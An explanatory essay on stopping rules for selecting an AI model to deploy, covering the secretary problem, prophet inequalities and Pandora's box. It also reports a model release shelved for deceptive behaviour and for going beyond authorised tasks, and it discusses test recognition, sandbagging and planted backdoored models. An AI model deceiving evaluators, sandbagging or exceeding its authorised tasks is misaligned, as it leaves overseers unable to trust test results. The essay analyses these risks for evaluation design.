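# Choosing an AI model to deploy when candidates are evaluated one at a time and may respond strategically

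## The decision and its parts

Choosing an AI model to deploy usually means testing several and taking one. Tests take time and money, so whoever is choosing eventually has to stop and decide. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have worked out good rules for when to stop, under various assumptions. The rules change when the makers of the models, or the models themselves, adjust their behaviour to how the choice is made.

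In a hypothetical example, a developer has five training runs of a new model and will release one. The team can evaluate only one run at a time, and each evaluation takes three weeks, so testing all five would take fifteen weeks. After six weeks, the second run looks good. The developer must decide whether to release it or spend another three weeks evaluating the third run, which might be better.

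The developer is the selector, the person or organisation that evaluates candidates and decides which one to deploy. Each run is a candidate. When candidates come from outside, such as from vendors bidding for a contract, whoever produces or submits them is a supplier. The evaluation cost is the money, computing, labour or delay that one evaluation requires, measured in the same units as the value of the deployed model. Delay is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes how the company held back some large training runs until 28 August 2026 while it tightened the security of its training environment, which also delayed whatever those runs would have produced.

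Real releases look much like the invented case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 runs past 190 pages and covers tests ranging from biological weapons to chart reading. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots, which are copies of the model from different points in training, and bases its judgment of catastrophic risks on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Candidates sometimes fail. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that OpenAI had dropped a release planned for October after the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI moved on to another candidate, which came out nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).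 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model.

### What the best rule depends on

A stopping rule determines, after each evaluation, whether to choose a candidate now or continue evaluating. "Test three runs, then release the best" is a crude example. A threshold rule is a stopping rule that accepts the first candidate whose assessed value reaches a set level, such as "release the first run that scores 80". How well either rule works depends on the details of the decision.

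Some selection rules work only if the number of candidates is known in advance. One is the secretary rule, which rejects the first 37 per cent of candidates and then takes the first that beats them all. It has a success guarantee, meaning a proven lower bound on the chance of choosing the best candidate or on the value obtained. *Random-Order Models* (Gupta and Singla, 2020) describes the version in which the selector knows the number of candidates but has no idea of the range of scores. A score of 80 then means very little, because the next could be 81 or 8,000, so the selector can use only ranks, checking whether each candidate is the best so far.

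Actual scores become useful once the selector knows roughly what to expect. The other classic model, which the economist Martin Weitzman introduced in 1979, assumes this knowledge. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) surveys it and the many models derived from it. Each candidate is a closed box. The selector knows the odds of what each box contains, pays to open it, and can compare the value in hand with the prospects of the boxes still closed. AI developers are somewhere between the two classic models, because they have the scores of earlier AI models as a guide, but a new training method can produce results well outside the old range.

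Both models also assume that an evaluation reveals a candidate's value exactly, but AI evaluations are noisy. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), a paper on choosing among software agents (AI programs that write and repair code) with a limited testing budget, uses an accuracy gap of 6/n on a benchmark of n tasks as its yardstick. Six is the smallest number of disagreements, all in one agent's favour, that is significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided exact test. On 500 tasks, such a test cannot separate two agents less than 1.2 percentage points apart.

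The paper tested a rule that ends testing once every candidate's predicted gain in accuracy falls below a chosen fraction of that yardstick. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, with a quarter of the full budget available and the fraction set at 0.25, the rule cut budget use by 16.1 percentage points and lowered the selection score from 0.756 to 0.614. Early stopping seemed to barely lower the score on benchmarks that separated the agents poorly, but this may be because more testing on them would not have identified the best agent either.

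The number of tasks to run on each candidate is a separate decision from the number of candidates to test, although both draw on the same budget. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) set the number of tasks by checking results as they come in and stopping when the answer is precise enough for the decision at hand. On a leaderboard of models that handle images and text, this cut computing costs by 80 per cent for a selector who could accept a confidence interval 2.5 points wide.

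The selector may be able to deploy nothing new, as OpenAI did for nearly two months. *The Challenger* (2025) studies a firm that already runs one machine-learning model and can buy data in batches to train a rival. The firm may switch to the rival at some stage or discard it. If the costs are high enough, a firm with full knowledge does best to discard the rival before buying any data, so the right number of evaluations can be zero. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, describes staged tests that, besides accepting or rejecting a model, can pass it up for closer scrutiny or abstain.

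The choice also depends on the selector's aim, so people who agree on every fact can still disagree about which model to deploy. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a cautious model is certain to be worth 50, while a bolder one is worth 60 unless it fails badly, in which case it is worth minus 200. If the probability of failure is 10 per cent, the bolder model is better nine times out of ten, so a selector who wants the best chance of picking the best candidate chooses it. Its expected value is only 34, so a selector who cares about the average chooses the cautious model. If the probability of failure is 1 per cent, the bolder model's expected value rises to 57.4 and the selector who cares about the average chooses it too, but one who tolerates at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster still refuses it. Much of the theory on choosing the best candidate is therefore a poor guide to safety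 decisions, where picking the second best loses little and a rare failure may be an enormous loss.

### Why rejected models usually remain available

Recall is the ability to return to a candidate rejected earlier. Job applicants take other jobs and houses sell to other buyers, so much of the classical theory assumes that a rejected candidate is no longer available. But a rejected checkpoint (a saved state of a model during training) is a file that normally stays on disk, so the developer can return to it later for little more than the cost of storage.

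Machine-learning developers ordinarily assume recall, the ability to go back to an earlier candidate. *Don't stop me now* (2026) distinguishes two procedures for picking a checkpoint. In the first, the developer trains for a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training data), then picks the checkpoint that scored best on held-out data. In the second, the developer stops training early, commonly when the score hasn't improved for a set number of epochs, and still picks the best checkpoint so far rather than the last one.

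Recall changes the reason for stopping. A selector who cannot return to earlier candidates may lose the best one by continuing. Recall removes that risk, so the only reason to stop is that another evaluation is likely to be worth less than the money and time it takes. The developer with five runs would test all five if testing were free and instant. Since it is neither, the natural tool for deciding when to stop is a reservation value, the value already in hand at which one more evaluation is exactly worth the money and time.

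Rejected models can also come back in altered form. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI would keep the base of the rejected model and train it further for later versions. The result is technically a new candidate and needs a new evaluation.

Recall fails mostly for selectors who do not hold the model themselves. Outside reviewers' access before a release ranges from none to more than 20 business days, with some getting less than a week, and they cannot go back to a model once their access expires. A vendor can retire a version after a buyer has tested it but before the buyer purchases it. Developers keep their own checkpoints, but a release deadline can leave them too little time to finish safety tests on an earlier one. The theory closest to the buyer's position is search with uncertain recall, which Beyhaghi and Cai trace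 to Karni and Schwartz in 1977. A buyer may also be able to secure recall by paying for a contract clause that keeps the tested version available.

### Ways of working against the selection

A candidate is strategic if its behaviour, or its supplier's, depends on the selection rule, unlike the boxes in Weitzman's search model, whose contents are the same whoever opens them. The evaluator's opponent may be a supplier, an outsider or the model under test.

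Suppliers choose which results to publish and which models to submit. A vendor can publish only the benchmark where its model does best, or train twenty variants and submit the one that scored highest by luck. In other markets, a seller can profit by making its own product harder to inspect, according to research by Mark Armstrong that Beyhaghi and Cai summarise. The selector may also delegate the search to an agent with different interests, such as a consultant who earns commissions from vendors. Economists call the resulting loss the delegation gap.

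Outsiders can plant a candidate that scores well but is bad to deploy, or place one in the sequence to make the selection rule choose badly. A model with a hidden harmful behaviour on a public download site would be an example of the first kind. Gupta and Singla illustrate the second with two candidates, the first worth 1, and a selector who cannot return to a declined candidate. An opponent who knows the selector's fixed rule can make the second candidate worth far more than the first if the rule accepts the first, or nearly worthless if the rule declines it.

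Finally, a model with enough test recognition (the ability to tell an evaluation from real use) may behave differently when tested. The EU's code of practice for AI, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), already requires signatories to use methods that minimise "model deception during model evaluation". Developers look for it as well. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of checking 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests, from both partly trained snapshots and the final model, for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Zvi doubts that such checks will keep working, since they depend on the model revealing its intention in its visible reasoning. Forcing vendors to publish every result would not help, because the results themselves would be misleading.

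When a selector deals with suppliers, the outcome depends heavily on commitment, the selector's ability to announce a rule and stick to it even when breaking it would later benefit the selector. For example, a ministry has commitment if it promises to exclude any model with undisclosed safety results and then excludes the best model on offer for that reason. If suppliers expect the ministry to give in, they will ignore the announcement.

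An equilibrium is a set of behaviours in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. For example, if buyers treat a missing safety result as a bad one, vendors with good results publish them and only vendors with bad results withhold theirs, so the buyers' assumption is correct.

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence. Suppose one candidate in ten is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its selector would reject. Sound models pass a safety test 90 per cent of the time, and misaligned models pass it 20 per cent of the time (the false pass rate). A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment from 10 per cent to about 2.4 per cent (0.02 divided by 0.83). But if misaligned models learn to pass as often as sound ones, a pass leaves the chance at 10 per cent, and the test gives the selector no information.

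### Three common decisions

The features combine differently in checkpoint choice, in procurement and at a safety gate, where a developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

| Feature | Checkpoint choice | Procurement | Safety gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | Known once training ends | Roughly known, but new versions keep arriving | Open: the developer can train another |
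| Recall | Yes | Until access ends or the vendor retires the version | Yes, usually after further training |
| Evidence | Scores, cheap and fairly noisy | Noisy scores, or only ranks | Pass or fail, with some false passes |
| Deploying nothing new | Seldom considered | Allowed: keep the current model | Allowed, and essential |
| Usual aim | High expected value | High expected value after costs | Low chance of disaster |
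| Likeliest opposition | Little | Vendors who choose what to show or submit | The model's own behaviour under test |

One release can fall under more than one column. A developer may pick a checkpoint based on its scores and then send it to the safety gate. If it fails there, the choice of checkpoint is open again.

### Where the theory comes from

No standard model covers the whole decision. Several fields each study part of it and tend to hold the rest fixed. Work on optimal stopping and online algorithms provides rules for choosing when a rejected candidate can't be chosen later. Search theory, a branch of economics, covers costly evaluation, and mechanism design studies rules that still work when participants pursue their own interests. Research on AI evaluation is the best source on noisy tests and on models that may react to them.

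Combining the parts of the decision is hard because a small change in the assumptions can make an easy problem very difficult. Weitzman's original problem has a short, exact solution. But if the selector may take a box without opening it, finding the best policy becomes NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Beyhaghi and Cai credit the proof to Fu and colleagues. AI developers make a milder version of that change whenever they skip part of an evaluation. For example, Anthropic may skip its most laborious trials for a model that does not advance the frontier, because it considers them unlikely to change the risk assessment.

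Similarity between candidates makes the choice harder still. Weitzman's boxes are independent, whereas checkpoints from one training run share their data and most of their history, so a flaw in one probably exists in its neighbours. Chawla and colleagues showed in 2020 that when values can be correlated in any way and the selector has to learn the pattern from samples, no computationally efficient policy can guarantee a fixed fraction of what the best policy with a preset order of inspection would achieve. Real checkpoints are surely easier to handle than that worst case, but the solution for independent boxes is not guaranteed to work for them.

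## Choosing without a second chance

A buyer who tries each vendor's model for a week, one after another, may have to accept or decline each model before the next trial begins. Mathematicians call this the secretary problem, after a story about an employer who interviews applicants one at a time. Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, sets out the standard version in six assumptions. The employer has one post to fill and knows the number of applicants, n. The applicants arrive in random order, with every order equally likely. The employer can rank the applicants seen so far, without ties, and bases the decision only on those ranks. A rejected applicant cannot be called back. The employer succeeds only by choosing the best of all n applicants.

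### The secretary rule

A candidate that is not the best so far cannot be the best overall, so the selector should decline it. The selector therefore only has to decide whether to accept a record, meaning a candidate that beats everyone before it. A record in place i has an i/n chance of being the best of all n candidates, because that is the chance that the best candidate falls in the first i places, so later records are more likely to be the best. The chance of getting the best candidate by continuing never rises as candidates run out, because a selector with more candidates left could always ignore some of them. Gupta and Singla use these two facts to prove that the best rule is, for some r, to decline the first r − 1 candidates and then accept the next record.

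To find the chance of success, suppose the best candidate is in place j, where j is at least r. This has probability 1/n. The selector gets as far as place j only if the best of the first j − 1 candidates was among the r − 1 declined automatically, which has probability (r − 1)/(j − 1). Multiplying the two and adding up over every j from r to n gives

P(r) = (r − 1)/n × [1/(r − 1) + 1/r + … + 1/(n − 1)]

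With ten candidates, declining the first three and then accepting the next record selects the best candidate with probability 3/10 × (1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/9), or 0.399. The probability is 0.366 if the selector declines the first two and 0.398 if it declines the first four. Comparing accepting with continuing at each record leads to the same rule. If the third candidate is a record, it has a 0.3 chance of being the best, while continuing succeeds with probability 0.399, so the selector should decline it. If the fourth is a record, the probabilities are 0.4 for accepting and 0.398 for continuing, so the selector should accept it.

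The rule can fail in two ways. In 30 per cent of cases, the best candidate is among the first three, so nothing later beats it and the selector ends up with the tenth candidate or none. In another 30 per cent, the selector accepts a candidate that beats all those before it and never sees the best one.

Let x be the share of candidates declined automatically. As n grows, the sum approaches an integral, and the chance of success approaches −x ln x. This is largest when ln x = −1, so x = 1/e, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of success is also 1/e. The maximum chance therefore hardly depends on the number of candidates. It is 0.399 with ten candidates and 0.368 with a million, while a random pick from a million would almost never find the best.

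Few buyers think the second best of ten models is worthless. Agrawal and Saxena (2026), in *Some Variations of the Secretary Problem*, count any of the top three as a success and find that the chance of success rises considerably and the best cutoff comes earlier. With ten candidates, a direct calculation gives about a 71 per cent chance of ending up with one of the top three, whether the selector declines the first two or the first three. (This assumes the selector takes the tenth if nothing earlier qualifies.)

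### When every evaluation costs something

The secretary rule ignores the resources each evaluation uses, and it requires many evaluations. The selector always examines the first r − 1 candidates, and continues past a later candidate j only if the best of the first j was among those r − 1, which has probability (r − 1)/j. Adding up these probabilities gives an average of (r − 1) + n × P(r) evaluations. For ten candidates, that is about seven. For large n, each term is about n/e, so the average is about 2n/e, or 74 per cent of the candidates.

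Suppose the best candidate is worth 1, any other is worth nothing, and each evaluation costs c. The expected gain is 1/e and the expected cost is 2cn/e, so the selector loses on average once c exceeds 1/(2n). For ten candidates, the exact limit is 0.057, slightly above the formula's 0.05. A buyer who gains $1 million from the best of ten models and nothing from any other would lose money on average if each evaluation cost more than about $57,000.

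The selector should change the rule well before that. At a cost of 0.04 per evaluation, declining the first two of the ten yields an average of 0.139 after costs, against 0.119 for declining the first three. Above about 0.048, every rule of this form does worse than picking one at random without testing any. That comparison makes sense only if the selector cares about nothing but getting the best model, since an untested model may be dangerous as well as mediocre.

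In *The Secretary Problem with Interview Cost*, Bartoszyński and Govindarajulu (1978) combined a cost of observation with a payoff that depends on the chosen candidate's rank. In *Optimal Stopping with Sampling Cost*, Lorenzen (1981) let the total cost grow in different patterns and found that the best rule no longer has a simple cutoff.

For example, suppose there are ten candidates and every evaluation is free except the third, which costs 0.25 because the selector has to rent a new testing facility. If the second candidate is the best so far, it has a 0.2 chance of being the best of all ten. Continuing is worth only 0.149 after the rent, so the selector should accept it. Once the rent is paid, continuing is worth 0.399, so the selector should decline the third candidate even if it is the best so far and has a higher chance, 0.3, of being the best of all ten.

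Lorenzen also solved the problem for a selector who wants the lowest expected rank, with 1 as the best, and pays the same amount for each interview. Minimizing expected rank is probably closer to a model buyer's aim than winning the all-or-nothing prize, because it gives some credit for choosing a candidate close to the best.

Delay causes a different kind of loss, since a model chosen late has less time in use. In *Opportunity costs in the game of best choice* (Crews, Jones and colleagues, 2019), each interview before the best candidate arrives multiplies the prize by a number θ slightly below 1. With an unlimited supply of candidates, the selector should decline about 0.435/(1 − θ) of them before accepting one that is better than all before it. That is 43 or 44 candidates if each interview reduces the prize by 1 per cent.

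As the cost shrinks towards zero, the success rate approaches 28 per cent, rather than the 37 per cent achieved without costs. Success is measured against someone who recognises the best candidate on arrival. The gap arises because the supply of candidates is unlimited, so even a tiny cost adds up. For ten candidates and a 1 per cent cost, the formula of Crews and colleagues gives 39.6 per cent, only slightly below the 39.9 per cent without costs.

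### When the selector knows what scores to expect

Ranks leave out a lot of information. A selector who knows that only one model in twenty scores above 95 can accept a 96 on the first day. *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (Goldstein, Suri and colleagues, 2017) calculates that, with ten candidates, knowing the distribution of scores raises the chance of choosing the best from 0.399 with ranks alone to 0.609. The selector should accept the first candidate if it falls in the top 8.4 per cent of the distribution, and should become less demanding as candidates run out.

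In their main study, 6,537 people played 48,336 games online, opening boxes of money and trying to stop at the largest sum. Nobody told the players what sums to expect, but each player's boxes came from the same distribution in every game. After a few games, their thresholds for stopping were surprisingly close to the best ones. An organisation that has tested many models may learn in the same way, though the players had the advantage of a fixed distribution.

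A selector who cares about the value of the chosen model, and not only about whether it is the best, needs different thresholds. Ferguson describes a solution that Leo Moser published in 1956 for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The selector works backwards from the last candidate. With one candidate left, continuing is worth 0.5 on average, so the selector should accept a current candidate worth more than 0.5. If continuing with m candidates left is worth E, continuing with m + 1 left is worth (1 + E²)/2, the average of the larger of E and a new draw.

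On a scale of 0 to 100 with ten candidates, the selector should accept the first if it scores above 85.0, the second above 83.6, and so on down to 50 for the ninth. The chosen candidate scores 86.1 on average, while the best of the ten scores 90.9. If the selector instead follows the secretary rule and takes the tenth candidate when no earlier one qualifies, the average is 72.5.

Real candidates rarely share one distribution. A vendor's routine update may have predictable scores, while a start-up's first model could be excellent or useless. The prophet inequality covers such cases by comparing the selector with a prophet who sees every value in advance and takes the highest. If the values are independent and the selector knows their distributions, the selector can use a fixed threshold to get, on average, at least half the prophet's expected value. Karisani, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues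 (2026), in *The Secretary Problem with Predictions and a Chosen Order*, cite this as the classical result in the field.

For the proof, let M be the highest value and let the threshold T be half its expected value, E[M]. Let p be the chance that at least one candidate reaches T. The selector takes the first candidate that reaches T, so it receives T with probability p, plus whatever that candidate is worth above T.

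The selector evaluates each candidate with probability at least 1 − p, because that is the probability that no candidate reaches T. Whether the selector evaluates a candidate depends only on earlier values, which are independent of the candidate's own. The selector's expected excess over T is therefore at least 1 − p times the sum of every candidate's expected excess over T. That sum is at least the expected excess of the highest value, which is at least E[M] − T = T. The selector's total expected value is at least pT + (1 − p)T = T, half the prophet's expected value.

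An example with two candidates shows that no rule can guarantee more than half the prophet's average. The first candidate is always worth 1. The second is worth 100 with probability 1 per cent and otherwise nothing. The selector gets 1 on average whether it accepts the first or waits for the second. The prophet gets 100 one time in a hundred and 1 the rest of the time, or 1.99 on average. Making the second candidate's high value larger and proportionally less likely brings the ratio as close to half as one likes.

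If all candidates come from the same known distribution, the guarantee rises to about 0.745 of the expected maximum, using thresholds that fall as candidates run out. These figures are minimums, and results are better in ordinary cases. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, half the expected maximum is 45.5, and a selector who uses this as the threshold averages 72.7. A fixed threshold of 80 raises the average to 84.6 if the selector takes the tenth candidate when none of the first nine reaches 80.

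Selectors have to estimate these distributions. *The Secretary Problem with Predictions* (Fujii and Yoshida, 2023) points out that related guarantees, for candidates with known distributions that arrive in random order, no longer hold if the distributions are even slightly wrong. The single threshold seems less fragile, because its proof uses only the expected maximum. A selector who overestimates it by 20 per cent sets T at 60 per cent of its true value, and the same argument still guarantees 40 per cent of that value. But a slight change to a distribution can alter the expected maximum a lot, as the 1 per cent chance of 100 did above.

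*Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* (2025) examines a selector whose estimated distribution may be wrong, such as a developer relying on last year's scores. It evaluates a rule by its consistency, the share of the best possible value the rule secures when the estimate is right, and its robustness, the share it secures however wrong the estimate is.

### Using cheap scores as predictions

Before running its own tests, a buyer can usually look up each model's public benchmark results and use them to predict what those tests will show, though the predictions may be poor. Fujii and Yoshida studied this version of the secretary problem, in which each candidate has a predicted value and candidates arrive in random order. They measure prediction quality by ε, the largest relative error among the candidates. A candidate's relative error is the difference between its predicted and actual values,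 divided by the actual value.

Under their rule, the selector starts by trusting the predictions, waiting for the candidate with the highest predicted value and accepting it on arrival. If the prediction error exceeds 0.646 for that candidate or any that arrives before it, the selector stops trusting the predictions. From then on, the selector follows a version of the secretary rule, accepting the first candidate that arrives after 31.3 per cent of the testing period and is better than all earlier ones. The selector secures a fraction of the best candidate's value equal to the larger of (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) and 0.215, without having to know ε in advance.

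If no prediction is off by more than 10 per cent, this guarantees 82 per cent of the best value. A buyer who took the favourite without testing anything would have the same guarantee. The evaluations add only the floor of 0.215, so they are worth running as protection against bad predictions. The secretary rule without predictions guarantees 1/e of the best value, or about 37 per cent, so the predictions improve the guarantee only if the largest error is below about 46 per cent.

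The trigger also reacts mostly to overrated models. A model predicted to score 75 that scores 40 has an error of 0.875, so the selector stops trusting the predictions. One predicted to score 40 that scores 75 has an error of only 0.467, so the selector keeps waiting for the favourite. An underrated model must be worth nearly three times its predicted value to set off the switch, which is almost impossible on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100 if the model was predicted to score above 35.

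A selector who wants the full benefit of accurate predictions has to give up some protection against bad ones. If the favourite arrives first and performs exactly as predicted, the selector has to accept it, and so misses any later model that the predictions badly underrated. Fujii and Yoshida show that no rule that secures this full benefit can guarantee more than 0.348 when predictions are bad, which is below the 0.368 of the ordinary secretary rule. Karisani and colleagues cite later work that lowers this limit to 0.33. Their own rule, which sometimes declines the favourite at random once the predictions have proved unreliable, raises the proven guarantee from 0.215 to 0.221.

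They get a larger improvement, to 0.262, by letting the selector choose when to test the favourite. Testing it first is a mistake in the worst case, because with no recall the selector accepts the favourite before discovering that another model was underrated. Testing it last is also bad, because the selector rejects every other model for a favourite that may be overrated. Their rule tests the favourite 64 per cent of the way through the testing period, roughly sixth or seventh of ten, and the others in random order.

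Random order is probably much of the reason a selector can get near-perfect results from good predictions and still have a reasonable floor under bad ones. *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (2026) finds a much harsher tradeoff when the distributions are known and an opponent may choose the predictions: the shares guaranteed when predictions are right and when they are wrong cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. A selector can reach that limit by flipping a weighted coin at the start to decide whether to follow the predictions. For example, following them with probability 0.6, and otherwise using a rule that secures half, guarantees 80 per cent if the predictions are right and 20 per cent if they are wrong.

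The trade-off almost disappears for a selector who can keep many candidates, such as a company shortlisting many models for further tests. *Multiple-Choice Secretary Problem with Predictions* (2026) gives a rule for keeping k candidates that selects the best k when the predictions are right. When they are wrong, the share of value lost shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, as it does for the best rules without predictions. A company that will deploy only one model gains little from this unless it can retest the whole shortlist.

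### Which assumptions fail in practice

| Rule | What the selector must know | Order of candidates | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary rule | The number of candidates | Random | The best candidate, with probability about 0.37 |
| Single threshold | The expected maximum of independent values | Any fixed order | Half the expected maximum |
| Falling thresholds | The one distribution that all candidates share | Any, since all are alike | About 0.745 of the expected maximum |
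| Predictions, random order | A predicted value for each candidate | Random | (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) of the best value, or 0.221 if larger |
| Predictions, chosen order | A predicted value for each candidate | Favourite at 64 per cent, the rest random | (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) of the best value, or 0.262 if larger |

The two rules based on known distributions require independent values, which related models do not have. Suppose the first of ten candidates is worth 1, and each later one is worth ten times its predecessor with probability one in ten and otherwise nothing. Once a candidate is worth nothing, so are all the rest. The selector's average reward is 1 under any stopping rule. The prophet averages 9.1, so the selector gets about 11 per cent of the expected maximum instead of half. Real scores don't multiply like this, but a run of related models can improve and then fail together.

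Developers choosing among their own checkpoints violate a different assumption because they have recall, meaning they can return to earlier candidates. The guarantees still hold, since developers don't have to use this option, but automatically rejecting the first 37 per cent of candidates then makes little sense. The next section covers search with recall. In an intermediate case, selectors can ask for an earlier candidate but may be refused. Ferguson's example is the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who considered eleven women for his second marriage. After meeting the fifth, he let friends persuade him to propose to the fourth. She turned him down because he had waited too long, and he married the fifth.

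For a buyer who cannot return to a rejected model, random order is the assumption most likely to fail. AI models improve from month to month, so later models are more likely to be the best. Vendors may also choose when to submit, and a vendor that knows the buyer is using the secretary rule has no reason to go first. An outsider could do more harm by planting one early model with an unbeatable score, which would make the buyer decline every model after it.

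Even a steady upward trend changes the rule considerably. Crews and colleagues show that in a very large field, if each place is more likely than the one before to hold the best candidate by any fixed percentage, the selector should wait for the last candidate. With ten candidates and an increase of 20 per cent per place, their formula gives the selector a 50 per cent chance of choosing the best candidate by declining the first five, compared with 43 per cent by declining the usual three.

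If all the models are available when testing begins, the buyer can draw lots to make the order random. If some of them do not exist yet, the buyer should reject more of the early ones than the secretary rule advises.

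## Paying for each evaluation, with earlier candidates still available

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the best stopping rule for a selector who can return to earlier candidates. In its model, known as Pandora's box, candidates can differ in their prospects and evaluation costs, and the selector may deploy only a candidate it has evaluated. The selector aims to maximise the expected value of the deployed candidate minus the total cost of evaluation.

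### How the rule works

Suppose the best candidate so far is worth v and the next has an unknown value V. If V turns out higher, the selector gains V − v. If it turns out lower, the selector keeps the earlier candidate and loses only the evaluation cost, c. The expected gain before costs is therefore E[max(V − v, 0)], where E stands for the average over the possible values of V. This gain shrinks as v rises. The candidate's reservation value, σ, is the value of v at which the gain exactly equals the cost:

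E[max(V − σ, 0)] = c

The selector calculates σ for each candidate using only that candidate's distribution and cost. It then evaluates candidates in descending order of σ and stops once the best value found exceeds every remaining σ. It deploys the best candidate found, which may be from several evaluations ago.

In a made-up example, candidates are unlimited, each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and each evaluation costs 0.02. The chance that a candidate exceeds σ is 1 − σ, and the average excess when it does is (1 − σ)/2. The product of the two, (1 − σ)²/2, equals the evaluation cost when σ = 0.8, so the selector should accept the first candidate worth at least 0.8. One candidate in five is that good, so the search takes five evaluations and costs 0.1 on average. The accepted candidate is worth 0.9 on average, which leaves 0.8 after costs. This net payoff equals σ because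 a selector holding a candidate worth exactly σ would do equally well, on average, by accepting it or starting the search again.

A selector who fixes the number of evaluations in advance does worse, needing nine evaluations instead of five to reach the same average value of 0.9. The best fixed number is six, which gives a net value of 0.737.

In general, σ in this example is 1 − √(2c), and the average number of evaluations is 1/√(2c). If a developer automates part of its testing and cuts the cost of an evaluation to a quarter of what it was, it should run twice as many evaluations on average and will spend half as much in total.

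With ten candidates, the threshold stays at 0.8 until the last one, whereas the thresholds for a selector without recall fall as candidates run out. There is about an 11 per cent chance that none of the ten reaches 0.8, in which case the selector goes back to the best of them. The net payoff is 0.792, compared with 0.778 for a selector without recall who faces the same costs and uses the best falling thresholds. Recall is therefore worth 0.014, less than the cost of one evaluation. With two candidates it is worth more, 0.034, because the selector is more likely to need it. A buyer could make the same comparison to decide how much to pay for a contract clause that keeps tested versions available.

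The rule evaluates candidates one at a time so that the team can use each result to decide whether another evaluation is worthwhile. That advantage can disappear if the main drawback of evaluating is delay and the team could run several evaluations at once. If the 0.02 deducted per evaluation in the example represents three weeks of delay, testing ten candidates side by side incurs that deduction only once and nets 0.889.

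### Which candidate to evaluate first

When candidates differ, the order of evaluation matters too. Suppose two candidates each cost 5 to evaluate. Candidate A is worth 50 or 70 with equal probability. Candidate B is worth 200 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. For A, the equation is 0.5 × (70 − σ) = 5, so σ is 60. For B, it is 0.1 × (200 − σ) = 5, so σ is 150. The selector should evaluate B first because its σ is higher, even though B is worth only 20 on average and A is worth 60.

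Evaluating B first nets 64.5. The selector pays 5, deploys B one time in ten, and otherwise pays another 5 and deploys A. Evaluating A first nets 64, and evaluating A alone nets 55. A selector who starts with A should always go on to evaluate B, because even when A is worth 70, evaluating B brings an expected gain of 13 and costs 5. A selector who starts with B can skip A if B turns out to be worth 200. Starting with B therefore saves 5 one time in ten, which accounts for the difference of 0.5.

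In Weitzman's own example, one of the two boxes has the higher average, the lower cost, the higher minimum and the lower variance, yet it is best to open the other one first, as Beyhaghi and Cai point out. The safer box costs 15 to open and is worth 55 or 100 with equal probability. The riskier one costs 20 and is worth 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing. Their reservation values are 70 and 140, respectively. Opening the riskier box first nets 78 on average, and by direct calculation the other order nets 75.

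Risky candidates come early because the selector can discard the failures. A terrible result does no more harm than a mediocre one, so only the chance of an excellent result makes a candidate worth testing early. Suppose a vendor's routine update has an expected score of 70 with a standard deviation of 10, while a start-up's first model has an expected score of 65 with a standard deviation of 20. If the scores follow normal distributions and an evaluation costs the equivalent of 1 point, the reservation values are about 79 and 90, so the buyer should test the start-up's model first. This reasoning depends on the evaluation catching the failures. If a dangerous model can pass, a large spread also brings a risk of deploying one.

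*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) shows that choosing the evaluation with the largest immediate gain after costs can be wrong. In its example, the selector already has a candidate worth 10 and can evaluate two more for 1 each. The first is worth 14 with probability one half, and the second is worth 18 with probability one fifth; otherwise, each is worth nothing. The immediate gains are 1 and 0.6, which favour the first. But starting with the second nets 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for starting with the first. The reservation values, 12 and 13, correctly favour the second. The loss from looking only one step ahead is small here, but it can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

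### Why no other rule does better

A separate calculation for each candidate gives the best overall plan, which is surprising because a plan could choose each evaluation in light of all earlier results. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a short proof of this that Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2016. The proof is easier to follow if we imagine an investor who pays for every evaluation and in return receives whatever the deployed candidate is worth above its reservation value.

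Each evaluation costs the investor c and returns at most E[max(V − σ, 0)] on average, which equals c by the definition of the reservation value σ. So the investor at best breaks even, and does so only if the selector deploys every evaluated candidate whose value exceeds its reservation value.

The selector, meanwhile, evaluates candidates for free but receives at most σ from any of them, so each candidate is worth its capped value, the smaller of V and σ. The selector's average payoff cannot exceed the expected highest capped value among all the candidates. Since the investor never makes money on average, a selector who pays for its own evaluations cannot exceed this bound either.

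Weitzman's rule achieves this limit. The selector evaluates candidates in descending order of σ, so a candidate whose value exceeds its own σ also exceeds the σ of every remaining candidate. The selector therefore stops and deploys it, and the investor breaks even. The deployed candidate also has the highest capped value, since every candidate left unevaluated has a lower cap. In the example with A and B, A's capped value is 50 or 60 and B's is 150 or nothing. The higher of the two averages 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 55, or 64.5, which is what the selector nets on average by evaluating B first.

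Capped values are also useful when earlier candidates are no longer available. Kleinberg and colleagues used them to extend the prophet inequality to candidates that cost something to evaluate. A simple threshold rule secures at least half of the best achievable net payoff, even if the vendors set the order of the trials.

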